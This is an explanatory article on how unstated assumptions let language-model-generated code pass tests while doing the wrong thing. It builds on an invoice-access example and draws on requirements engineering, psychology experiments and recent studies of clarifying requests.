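# Unstated assumptions in checking machine-generated software

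## What an unstated assumption is and how it breaks a program

An unstated assumption is something that a program or its user relies on but that nobody included in the request for the program. People can now describe a program in a few sentences of ordinary language and have a language model write it, but they leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. The model has to settle the omitted points somehow, and the person who left them out tends to overlook them again when checking the result. Generated code (program text written by a language model, whether or not a person later edits it) can therefore run smoothly, pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

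The request is what the person types. A requirement is something the program must do or must not do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A specification is the written statement of requirements against which someone checks the program. For small jobs, the request is often the only specification. A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the output with what it should be. The oracle is whatever determines what the output should be. It is usually an expected value that the test's author typed in, but it can also be a general rule, a trusted older program or a person looking at the screen.

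### The invoice function

Take a constructed example. A company has 1,000 customers and has sent each of them 10 invoices, numbered 1 to 10,000 in customer order. Its website already makes customers log in. An employee asks a model for a function (a named piece of program that takes inputs and hands back a result) that gives a logged-in customer an invoice when the customer enters its number. The model writes:

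```
def get_invoice(customer, number):
    return invoices[number]
```

The second line looks up the invoice with that number and returns it. The employee then writes some tests by hand. Customer 1 requests invoice 1, customer 12 requests invoice 117, and customer 800 requests invoice 7,995. Each customer requests their own invoice and the program returns the correct one, so all the tests pass.

The employee assumed that customers would be allowed to see only their own invoices, but nobody wrote this down. The function does not enforce it, so customer 12 can enter any number up to 10,000 and read what another customer bought and paid.

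With 1,000 customers and 10,000 invoices, there are 10,000,000 combinations of a customer and an invoice. The invoice belongs to the customer in 10,000 of them. The function should refuse the other 9,990,000, or 99.9%, but it doesn't. The employee tested only combinations from the remaining 0.1%, and could have tested all 10,000 of those without finding the error. Ordinary use rarely reveals it either, because customers mostly open their own invoices.

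The flaw is common. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) also use an invoice example in *ABSENTIA*, where a web page checks only that the visitor has logged in, then fetches the invoice by number alone. Security engineers call the wider class broken access control. It has topped the security organisation OWASP's list of main web risks since 2021, as Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Suspected Until Inspected*. The form in which a user reaches someone else's record tops OWASP's separate list for programming interfaces. In November 2025, a broken access control flaw at OpenReview, which runs peer review for many machine-learning conferences, exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 submissions. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers reset scores to their earlier values and reassigned the area chair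 of every submission, but they could not restore anonymity. Duarte and colleagues do not link this flaw to generated code, so the case shows the harm such an error can do, not how often models make it.

Duarte and colleagues also observe that the same invoice code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. The code is wrong here because it breaks a rule of this business, not a general rule of programming. A reader can sometimes infer such a rule from the surrounding code, for instance because every invoice record carries an account number. A domain convention is a rule of a trade or organisation that nobody can work out from the program. For example, if only the accounts department knew that a parent company may read its subsidiaries' invoices, that rule would be a domain convention.

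### Wu's definition

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, gives a definition precise enough to apply to a particular program. Take a request and the code that a model produced from it. A proposition is an "implicit assumption", in Wu's wording, if

- it is absent from the request,
- the code behaves as if it were true, and
- at least one alternative to it would also satisfy the request and would produce a meaningfully different program.

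Two programs are "meaningfully different" if they visibly behave differently on at least one input that the request does not exclude. Differences in trivia such as variable names don't count. The proposition "any logged-in customer may read any invoice" qualifies as an unstated assumption. It is absent from the employee's request, the function behaves as if it were true, and the alternative of letting only an invoice's owner read it fits the same request but gives a different result on 9,990,000 combinations.

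Wu's own main example is a one-sentence request for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token, the string that keeps a visitor logged in. A typical model's answer takes fewer than a dozen lines and settles five matters that the sentence leaves open. It stores passwords with MD5, a scrambling method too weak for the purpose. Its tokens never expire. After three failed attempts it raises a bare error. It keeps sessions in memory, with no permanent storage behind them, and it finds users by going through a list one at a time. Even a seven-line function that finds two numbers adding up to a target has its share: it returns the positions of the numbers and not the numbers, it stops at the first pair, it returns an empty list if there is no pair, and it spends memory to gain speed. (That last one sits awkwardly with the definition. A slower method would return the same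 answers, so the choice counts as an assumption only if running time counts as behaviour.)

Wu calls the resulting defects "working-but-wrong". Wu assembled 180 generated programs to test a tool for extracting assumptions, and every program contained at least two, with a mean of 3.8. Wu chose the tasks for their ambiguity, so these figures don't indicate the rate in everyday requests.

### Missing behaviour and unnoticed dependence

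Wu's definition starts from the code, while the definition at the start of this section also includes what the user relies on. Anyone checking a program has to do different work for each.

In the invoice case, the person relies on something the code does not do. A reader can go over the function a dozen times and see a correct lookup, because the error is a missing condition. Its absence from the function doesn't prove that the program is wrong, since another part of the website might already restrict customers to their own invoices. Duarte and colleagues point out that calling any check missing is a claim about the whole application.

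Code can also rely on something the person has not noticed. In *Assumptions Management in Software Development*, Lewis, Mahatham and Wrage (2004) recorded the assumptions in a Java program of their own at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. One function, which compared two positions in a file, worked only if every line had fewer than a million characters. Another piece of code joined two of each record's text fields to make a key that was assumed to be unique. The team rejected that assumption on review because programmers copy and paste, and two copied records would get the same key. In both places, the code contained something that could prompt a reader to question it. A reader who wonders why the number 1,000,000 appears in a comparison of file positions has nearly found the problem.

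Logically, one can restate either case as the other. The invoice function "relies on" every customer being entitled to every invoice, so it fits Wu's definition. But a reader can look for unnoticed dependence by starting with the code and asking what each line needs to work, whereas to find missing behaviour the reader must already know the rule.

Unstated assumptions were a problem before language models. Lewis and colleagues observed that human developers seldom document their assumptions, and that the people who could judge those assumptions check them even less often. Wu argues that models make the problem worse because they go from a sentence to a program in one step. Conventional development moves from requirements to design to code, and each step gives someone a chance to notice an ambiguity. The argument is plausible, but Wu does not support it with a comparison of the two ways of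 working.

### Specifications and the world outside

Writing the rule down helps, but a specification can be complete on its own terms and still fail to deliver what the customer wanted. "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), by the software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, explains why. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list for students, condenses their definitions. The environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true there. A specification is a property that programmers can implement directly and that supports the requirement. Zave says that where requirements are concerned, the environment is the only thing.

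Between the specification and the requirement stand the environment assumptions, beliefs about the world outside the program: its users, data, hardware and other software. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relationship as

E, S ⊢ R

where E is the set of statements about the environment, S the specification and R the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows by deduction from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Take away E and the deduction fails, however good S is.

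Jackson's example is a lift. The customer requires the car to stop at the floor. The program can't detect the car's position directly, but it can switch a motor and read a sensor, so its specification is to switch the motor off when the floor's sensor comes on. Whether that satisfies the customer depends on facts about the equipment. A rising car triggers the sensor 8.25 inches below the floor and rises another 8 inches after the motor is switched off, so it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is fine. If a worn brake lets the car rise 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches too high and passengers trip on the way out. The program still meets its specification, so a test that compares the two would still pass.

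Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes cases where a false assumption about the world caused harm or could have caused it. An Airbus A320 had a serious incident while landing at Warsaw on a rainy day, possibly because its braking logic assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. On a film of water, a plane can slide without its wheels turning. In a worked example, a controller releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Switching on the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so it can release the handbrake too.

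Suppose the employee with the invoices now specifies that the function must return an invoice only to the account that owns it. This meets the requirement that outsiders do not read a customer's charges only if nobody but the customer uses the account. If a small firm shares one password, a bookkeeper who left last year and still knows it can read the firm's charges even though the function meets its specification. The new rule will also have exceptions, such as support staff or a customer's accountant. Jackson thought this unavoidable because any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

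Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change for three decades, developed a similar idea into a principle in the late 1980s. Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, distinguish programs that people judge only against a formal specification from programs that people use for some activity in the world. They argue that the world has an unbounded number of properties and a program is finite, so whoever builds a program of the second kind leaves out all but a few of them. Each omission is an assumption that the omitted thing does not matter, so the program embeds an infinite set of assumptions, any of which can be false or become false. They conclude that the program's results are never certain, even if it satisfies a formal specification, and that no one can know exactly where the uncertainty lies. Their examples include control software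 for a particle accelerator whose designers ignored the moon's gravitational pull, and the practice of storing years as two digits, which worked until programs had to handle dates after 1999.

The number of assumptions is infinite partly because it includes harmless ones, such as the invoice function ignoring the moon. Still, the argument shows that no list of assumptions can be complete, so anyone checking a program has to choose which ones to pursue. It offers no way to make that choice and no estimate of how often an ignored property turns out to matter. Lehman and Ramil recommend recording assumptions as they arise, reviewing them regularly, and giving each programmer a precise specification for each small task so that fewer assumptions slip in unconsidered. They add that even a small, well-specified part again depends on assumptions about the world as soon as it runs inside a larger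 system.

### Where the undetected errors lie

For a program that has already passed its tests, the search can be narrower. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, an audit of work by coding agents (language models that read files, run tools and edit code over many steps), compare three sets of behaviour, each contained in the next:

behaviour the tests check ⊆ behaviour the request requires ⊆ behaviour a correct reference program shows

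The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". If the ownership rule counts as one of the request's requirements, the sets for the invoice function look like this.

| Set | Contents in the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Tests check | A few customers receive their own invoices |
| Request requires | All 10,000 permitted combinations return the invoice; the other 9,990,000 end in a refusal |
| Reference program shows | All of that, plus incidental choices such as the wording of the refusal |

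Passing the tests shows only that a program does what was requested in the cases the tests check. It may still violate requirements that the tests don't cover, which for the invoice function include every missing refusal. The reference program also makes choices that the request leaves open, and a correct program can make them differently. For example, one program may answer "no such invoice" and another "not allowed", so a checker who insisted on an exact match with the reference would raise a false alarm.

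One program in the audit had an error that a small gap in the official tests left undetected. The program was supposed to let programmers assign new values to selected elements of a list, including in reverse order. In the tests, the new values always came from a separate list. The agent's program wrote into the original list as it went along, so it failed when someone assigned a list to itself in reverse.

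What a request requires is less clear-cut than the diagram suggests. Yao and colleagues count both explicit requirements and those that follow from the request combined with the existing project's documented behaviour. In one task, the reference program could write its output to a file whose name contained a colon. The request included only a hint of this, and many of the agents' programs could not do it. Yao and colleagues treated the omission as a defect in the request and did not mark the programs down.

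By the same reasoning, whether the invoice function or the request is at fault depends on the context. If the company's website documentation says that customers see only their own orders and payments, the ownership rule follows and the function violates it. If nothing in the request or the project points to ownership, the request is at fault. Customers' data leaks in both cases, but a careful reader of the project could find the error only in the first. In the second, somebody who knows the business has to supply the rule.

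The nesting is itself an assumption. Yao and colleagues state that they take each task to be well formed. Benchmarks come with a reference program, but a person who asks a model for new software usually has none to compare with. Tests can also demand something the request does not, since their author may type in a wrong expected value. And when one person writes both the request and the tests, an omission in one is likely to recur in the other. The employee had no expected value for customer 12 requesting invoice 500 because that possibility had not occurred to them.

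## Why people do not notice what they take for granted

Imagining customer 12 asking for invoice 500 takes no expertise. If someone had asked the employee what should happen then, the employee would have said at once that the function must refuse. The employee knew the rule but didn't think of it when writing the request or when choosing the tests. Psychologists have studied several habits of mind that could produce such a lapse. Their classic experiments are decades old and did not involve generated code, and one of the effects was smaller when other researchers repeated the work.

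### A list with pieces missing

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure under headings. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start, to test whether people notice when a large part of the diagram is missing. One group of students saw the full tree, which had six headings with specific causes beneath them and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six headings removed. The researchers warned all the students that the headings probably did not cover every possibility. Each student then estimated how many of 100 delayed trips fell under each heading.

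A student who noticed that causes had been cut would have moved their share into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers, shown here as percentages.

| Heading | Full tree (93 students) | First cut tree (29) | Second cut tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | cut |
| Starting system | 19.5 | cut | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | cut |
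| Ignition system | 14.4 | cut | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | cut |
| Mischief | 5.1 | cut | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" if students had allowed for the cuts | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

With the first cut tree, the share of failures that students assigned to "all other problems" should have grown sixfold, but it didn't even double. They gave most of the missing share to the headings they could see, so their estimate for the battery rose from a quarter of failures to over two fifths. In a second study, people who saw a cut tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

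The researchers repeated the task with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The mechanics' figure for "all other problems" rose from 6.0% to 21.5% when it should have reached 44.1%, so they moved about 41% of the missing share to the right place. Students with the same cut tree moved 16%. This is a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the cuts as lay people. The groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew the subject better made a smaller error, though they still made one.

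*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* describes an experiment that tested three explanations for the students' error by varying the cover story and watching how people generated and sorted causes. The main reason was that causes people could not see did not come to mind. Vague headings made the error worse, since people could file an unlisted cause under a heading that was still there. None of the error came from trusting whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

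A set of tests is also a list of things that might go wrong. The employee's three tests all cover customers asking for their own invoices, and nothing in them points to any other kind of problem. If people read tests the way the students read the trees, a short list will also make the program look safer than a long one would. Nobody in these experiments read tests, so this is a guess, though a fairly safe one.

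Making the employee try harder to think of what is missing can backfire. In one of the experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to produce fewer. They found it hard to think of further reasons and took this as a sign that few were left. In later experiments, this happened mainly among people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more judged by the reasons they had recalled.

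### The curse of knowledge

The fault-tree experiments concern things that nobody has mentioned. People who reread their own requests have an additional problem, because they already know what they meant. People who know something tend to overestimate how much of it others know, a bias called the curse of knowledge.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured it with company earnings. First, 51 business students read short reports on eight companies and predicted each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students then read the same reports with the true 1980 figure filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. To do this well they had to ignore the true figure, and they earned a dollar for every guess within 10% of the right answer. The researchers expressed each guess as a mixture:

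guess = w × (true earnings) + (1 − w) × (first group's prediction)

The value of w is 0 for someone who ignores the true figure completely and 1 for someone who thinks everybody else could have foreseen it. In an invented example where the first group predicted $2.00, the company earned $3.00 and an informed student guessed $2.40, w is 0.4.

The informed students' guesses leaned towards the true figure. Students who had not seen that figure guessed the first group's predictions without this lean, so the extra knowledge caused the bias. Neither financial incentives nor practice removed it. The 13 students who heard the right answer after every guess did no better than the 19 who didn't. When two groups of nine students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, their bias was about half as large, although the difference was statistically significant for only three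 of the eight companies. The less biased traders were slightly more active, so they may have corrected the others through their prices. Someone who writes a request alone has no one else to correct their bias.

Diamond Shamrock, one of the eight companies, shows how the bias might work. It earned $3.37 per share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980, and the report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents. That detail stands out from the rest of the report only to a reader who already knows the 1980 figure. Such a reader sees it as the clue that explains the figure, and may suppose that any careful reader would have used it. Similarly, the employee knows that "an invoice" means one of the customer's own invoices, and when they reread the request, that meaning seems to be stated there.

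The best-known demonstration comes from *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions*, a Stanford dissertation (Newton, 1990). People tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but listeners named only 3 songs out of 120. Tappers hear the melody in their heads along with the taps, and it is hard for them to imagine hearing the taps alone. Much of the gap is due to the task, since a bare rhythm conveys very little of a song.

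Researchers have had trouble reproducing another well-known version of the effect. In a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in the red container first. Those who knew the violin was there said 34%, and those who knew only that it had been moved said 23%. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven large experiments and estimated that the true effect was less than half the original size. Abutto (2023), in *Replication of study 'The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs'*, tested 374 people and found 24% and 20% for the same two conditions, a difference that could be due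 to chance. Pooling the original with three replications, Abutto estimated an effect of about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 8.5, and called it negligible. "Small" would be fairer, since the interval excludes zero, although one of the four estimates was reconstructed from incomplete figures.

These replications concern one question about one story, so they don't affect the results of the earnings experiment or the tapping study. Still, a bias that nearly disappears when the other person's ignorance is easy to picture can't explain every omission in a request. The bias probably matters more when the writer has no particular reason to consider what the reader knows.

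### Testing the cases that should work

The employee had a second chance to catch the error when testing, but tested only requests from customers for their own invoices. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason described an experiment with the same structure. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule once they felt confident.

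A typical student guessed "numbers that go up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fitted the rule, so the student announced the guess, which was wrong. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so 1, 2, 50 would have fitted too, but someone who tries only sets that go up by two never finds that out. Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at the first announcement.

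Psychologists later called this a positive test strategy, in which people check a guess by trying cases that should get a yes if the guess is right. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that the strategy is often reasonable, and that its success depends on how the guess relates to the truth. It fails in Wason's task because the guess is narrower than the real rule. Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so a positive test always gets a yes.

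The invoice function is an example of this. The employee believes that it serves customers only their own invoices, but it serves them anybody's, so no test with a customer's own invoice can fail. If the model had instead written a function that refused some customers their own invoices, the same kind of test could have found the mistake. Testing the cases that should work is a decent way to find a program that does too little, but it cannot find one that does too much.

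Barbee Teasley, Laura Leventhal and colleagues applied the idea to software testing in two papers published in 1994. They had people test programs against a written specification and compared how often they chose inputs that the specification allowed and inputs that it ruled out. Testers at every level of experience favoured the allowed inputs, though greater expertise weakened the bias and a more complete specification may have too. An effect from the specification makes sense, because a tester who reads that the function must refuse other customers' invoices doesn't have to think of that check unaided. If the specification leaves the rule out, even a conscientious tester who works through every line will not arrive at customer 12 and invoice 500.

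### Why leaving out the obvious is usually sensible

Someone who tried to state every assumption would be very hard to work with, so not all unstated assumptions are due to carelessness.

In the essay "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described the expectations that people rely on in conversation. One of them, the maxim of quantity, is that speakers give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compared it to helping someone mend a car. If they need four screws, they expect you to hand them four, not two or six. Extra information can bore listeners, and it can also mislead them, because they assume there was a reason to mention it. If the employee had asked a colleague for a function that returns an invoice "and does not delete it afterwards", the colleague would have wondered whether an earlier function had deleted invoices.

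Customers also leave out the obvious. In a 1984 paper on product quality, Noriaki Kano and colleagues distinguished features that please customers from what they called "must-be" quality. People take must-be features for granted, so their presence causes no satisfaction, but their absence causes strong dissatisfaction. Customers do not praise a website for keeping their invoices private, for example. Asking customers what they want is a poor way to discover must-be features, so Kano's questionnaire includes two questions about each feature, one on how customers would feel if the product had it and one on how they would feel if it did not. Answers to the second question reveal must-be features, but only those the questionnaire's writer has already thought of.

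People leave some knowledge out of their requests because they can't put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Another, from an earlier book, was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given lean, the curve has to be sharper at lower speeds, in inverse proportion to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists could state this rule, though they follow it when they ride, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

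These gaps usually do little harm between people, because the person who receives a short request can fill in what it leaves out. A colleague who writes the invoice function has received invoices, knows who the customers are and can imagine the complaint if one of them saw a competitor's prices. The colleague would either add the ownership check without comment or ask whether customers should see any invoice or only their own.

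### Where a model's background stops matching

Much of this also applies to generated code. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including programs, manuals and complaints about faulty programs, and they pick up much of what people consider too obvious to mention. Nobody has to tell a model that showing an invoice shouldn't delete it. In Wu's two-number example, the model handled the case where no pair exists without being asked. A model can also supply things the requester has never heard of. A shop owner who knows nothing about storing passwords may still get a program that stores them properly.

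In Wu's login example, the model chose MD5, although warnings against using it for passwords have been widespread online for years. Even when a requirement appears in a model's training data, the model evidently may not apply it unless someone asks.

Other gaps are harder to close with more text. Human text includes many applications in which invoices are private and, as Duarte and colleagues noted, some in which they are shared documents. A model can learn from this text which arrangement is more common, but not which one a particular company uses. A domain convention that only the accounts department knows may never have been written down.

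Yao and colleagues point out that implicit requirements rest on background knowledge that the request does not state. In their example, many agents missed that a file name could contain a colon. The request described settings that joined the name of an output format to a file name, with a colon between them. The reference program handled the problem by splitting each setting at the first colon only, but the official tests never checked for this, and it was all but missing from the request. Because the benchmark's designers had set out to avoid weak tests, this is a better illustration than a careless omission would be.

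The person requesting the code can't see which background knowledge the model shares. Colleagues usually show what they don't know. A new employee is visibly new, hesitates over unfamiliar terms and asks questions. People also infer one ability from another, which works fairly well with humans because someone who can write a tidy invoice function has almost certainly also been a customer. A model may have no information about the particular business, yet its code looks equally finished whether it guessed or relied on something well established. Coding agents can ask questions too, but they have no reason to ask about a point they treat as settled.

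Experience may not help the person much either. As with Kano's must-be features, the person does not notice when a model meets an obvious requirement they left unstated. They also do not notice when neither they nor the model thought of a requirement and the omission has not yet caused harm. After a hundred requests that turned out fine, the person has learned that short requests are safe, but not which omitted requirements the model met and which have not mattered so far.

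### Forgotten, inexpressible and never imagined

How a checker should handle an omission depends on its cause. The easiest way to find the cause is to show the person who made it a concrete case and watch their reaction.

Someone who answers "of course not" knew the assumption but forgot to state it, as the employee did with the ownership rule. Because the person already knows the answer, almost any reminder will bring it to mind, such as a question, a checklist or a screen showing the wrong customer's invoice. But a checklist reminds people of what is on it and can make the rest seem less important than it is, as the fault-tree students showed.

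Sometimes a person can't state a rule but can easily judge examples. Suppose an experienced accounts clerk can tell at a glance which invoices look wrong, and the company wants a program that does the same. If asked for the rule, the clerk will probably give one that is neat but incomplete, and the model will implement it as stated. It is better to show the clerk a pile of invoices with the program's verdicts and have them mark the bad ones. Polanyi described a similar police method, in which witnesses who could not describe a face chose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and the police assembled the choices into a reasonable likeness. The clerk can judge only the invoices in the pile, however, so somebody has to make sure it includes the difficult ones.

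The third reaction is surprise. The employee may never have thought about the bookkeeper who left last year and still knows the firm's shared password. A question can still help, but the employee now has to make a decision rather than remember one, and the question has to come from outside their own experience. Slovic and colleagues cite a study of people living on flood plains, who tended to treat the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst that could happen. Experts also overlook possibilities. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems, and several early flights failed as a result.

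Rereading the request or interviewing its author probably won't be enough to find failures that nobody involved has imagined. Records of failures at other organisations can help, as can people who have worked under different conditions and test inputs that a machine picks without regard to what people find plausible. A model can also help because it has been trained on accounts of far more accidents than any one employee has experienced. It may well be able to identify the case of the former bookkeeper, but it may not mention it when the request says nothing about passwords.

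People can also leave out the same assumption for different reasons. A security engineer who leaves out the ownership rule has forgotten it, while someone building their first website may never have imagined that a visitor would type in another customer's number. A checklist entry that says "access control" is enough for the engineer, but the beginner needs to see a specific case, such as customer 12 opening invoice 500, which belongs to another customer.

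## Stating what is wanted before the code is generated

If the employee had added "only if the invoice belongs to that customer" to the request, the model would almost certainly have written the check. The hard part is thinking of that condition before the code is generated. People can try to find such missing conditions alone, by writing more or adding examples. They can also have the model question them, or give it the project's code and records in the hope that it finds the missing rules there.

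### Writing a fuller request

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured what happens to the parts of a request that the writer leaves out. They took 49 small programming problems from HumanEval+, a public collection, and wrote a clarified version of each that spelled out every constraint. Then they deleted some of the constraints and wrote a hidden test for each one. For example, one clarified request was to return only the unique values in a list, in ascending order. The shortened version asked for the unique elements without mentioning order. A stated test checked what the shortened version still required, and a hidden test checked that the values came back sorted. The researchers corrected faults in their own tests for 11 problems, after which the reference solutions passed every test.

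Two models wrote five solutions to each shortened problem. For each problem, the researchers calculated

violation rate = (solutions that pass the stated test but fail a hidden test) ÷ (solutions that pass the stated test)

and averaged the results, leaving out the two or three problems where no solution passed the stated test.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that passed the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
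| Average violation rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 40.4–68.1% | 50.0–76.5% |
| Problems where all passing solutions broke a hidden constraint | 25 | 27 |
| Problems where none did | 20 | 15 |
| Problems where some did | 2 | 4 |

The difference between the models could be due to chance, but it is striking that a model's solutions to a problem tended either all to break a constraint or all to satisfy the constraints. Claude always broke a constraint on 25 problems, and GPT-4.1 always did on 27, including the same 25. Generating more solutions or switching to the other model would not have helped with those 25.

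Some of the deleted constraints were far from obvious, so these figures are not simply the rate at which models miss what is too obvious to say. Haing and colleagues print only four problems in full, and two of them had such constraints. One asked for the case of every letter in a string to be swapped, but for the string to be reversed if it contained no letters. The shortened version asked only for the swap. Nobody who read it would think of turning "1234" into "4321", yet every solution that failed to do so counted as a violation. The other called for sorting a list upwards or downwards depending on whether the sum of its first and last elements was odd or even. Even the rule about sorting unique values, in the third problem, is a matter of taste, since another user might want the original order kept. In the fourth, every solution met a deleted requirement to list prime factors in ascending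 order, because the usual method produces them in that order.

The violation rate therefore combines violations of ordinary expectations and of arbitrary rules, in unknown proportions. It still shows that passing a stated test is little evidence that code meets unstated constraints.

Haing and colleagues did not run the models on the clarified requests, so their results don't show how much writing the constraints down would have helped. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared incomplete and complete requirements on 100 larger tasks, based on freelance jobs for which Upwork clients had paid at least $4,000. With only the client's incomplete opening request and some project files, GPT-5.6 Luna produced a program that passed every acceptance test in 6% of tasks. With the complete requirements, it did so in 75%. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5% and 71%. Part of this gap is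 due to details such as how to start the program and what form its output should take, which a model can get wrong in a program that otherwise does what the client wants.

The client could not have given those complete requirements at the start. A model reconstructed them later from the whole conversation between client and freelancer. In conversations where requirements emerged after the opening request, an average of 69% of those requirements emerged in the first quarter of the conversation.

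A checklist can speed this up. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts missing details into ten kinds: terminology, behaviour, edge cases, index and range limits, order of events, output format, rules for comparing and breaking ties, units, what belongs to a collection, and numerical precision. Working through these, the employee would soon ask what the function should return if an invoice number doesn't exist. But none of the ten explicitly covers who may see the result, because the list comes from self-contained programming exercises, which involve no customers or confidential data. "Behaviour" could include access rights, but only someone already thinking about them would read it that way. Given how the students in the fault-tree experiments treated missing branches, completing all ten entries might make the employee more confident that nothing was left out.

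### Examples and checkable statements

A single example can settle a question that a paragraph of description leaves open. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) considers a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, most models return 1, 2, 3, 4, but a user who wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once expects 1, 3, 4. Writing down the expected result for this list shows which reading is meant, while an example without a repeated number would fit both. The employee's three test cases have the same weakness, because a function can pass them whether or not it checks ownership.

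TiCoder, a system by Lahiri and others, searches for examples that separate the readings. It has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. Each answer eliminates some candidates. In a small study with 15 professional developers and short benchmark problems, the share of generated code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. TiCoder also depends on the candidates' outputs differing. If all the candidates give any invoice to anyone, their outputs for customer 12 and invoice 500 match, and the user never sees that case.

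Examples can also reinforce something the request already includes. In a task from ClarifyCodeBench, a model had to extend a string to the shortest possible palindrome. When Fang and colleagues removed the example, in which ABC becomes ABCBA, the model wrote a program that returns ABCCBA. They treat this as a missing requirement, but the request still contained the word "shortest", which the model followed only when it also had the example.

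Lahiri proposes going further and having tools translate a request into statements that a machine can check, which Lahiri calls intent formalization. The statements range from single tests, through conditions that the program checks as it runs, to logical specifications that a verifier checks for all inputs. At the far end are specialised languages in which the specification is detailed enough for a tool to generate the program from it. For the invoice function, one such statement might be:

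*if the function returns an invoice, that invoice belongs to the customer who asked*

This covers all 10,000,000 combinations, but a function that refuses everybody also satisfies it. Lahiri describes the same flaw in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong". It required everything in the result to be in both lists, but did not require the result to include everything the lists shared, so an empty result always passed.

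The automated check that caught the problem needs only some inputs with their correct outputs. A specification is sound, in Lahiri's sense, if it accepts all the correct outputs, and its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects. This works well if the examples are good. Suppose the employee's specification were only "return the invoice with the number requested". It would accept the correct output in all three of the employee's tests and reject any other invoice, so it would score perfectly on soundness and completeness even though it doesn't mention ownership. Lahiri accepts that only the user can really judge whether a specification is correct. A checkable statement helps in practice by giving the user something short and definite to disagree with.

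### Having the model ask

If the model asks questions, the person no longer has to imagine every case, but models seldom ask unprompted. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 reports of problems in open-source software and gave coding agents access to a simulated user who had the full report. Without an explicit instruction to ask, the agents almost never did. When questions were compulsory, every model solved more problems, and Claude Sonnet 4's success rate reached 89% of what it achieved with the full reports. When asking was optional but the instructions called it critical, Claude Sonnet 4 usually asked about the shortened reports but not the full ones, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

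Models that do ask questions tend to stop too soon. Fang and colleagues deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming tasks, about 1.6 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.3 questions per task. Where two details were missing, the most successful model asked about both in only 8% of tasks, and extended reasoning before answering made little difference. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-5.5, a newer model, on these tasks and found much the same. Although 59% of its questions were about a missing detail, it asked about only 15% of the missing details.

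CONTRA looks for the questions worth asking. It collects many candidate questions and drops those that are irrelevant or already answered in the request. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers, has the model write three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the two groups of programs reliably give different outputs for at least one input. In the invoice example, the question would be whether customers may read any invoice or only their own, and the two groups would differ when customer 12 requests invoice 500. But if the inputs included only customers requesting their own invoices, all six programs would agree and CONTRA would discard the question. With a limit of five questions per task, CONTRA raised the share of missing details that GPT-5.5 asked about from 15% to 37%.

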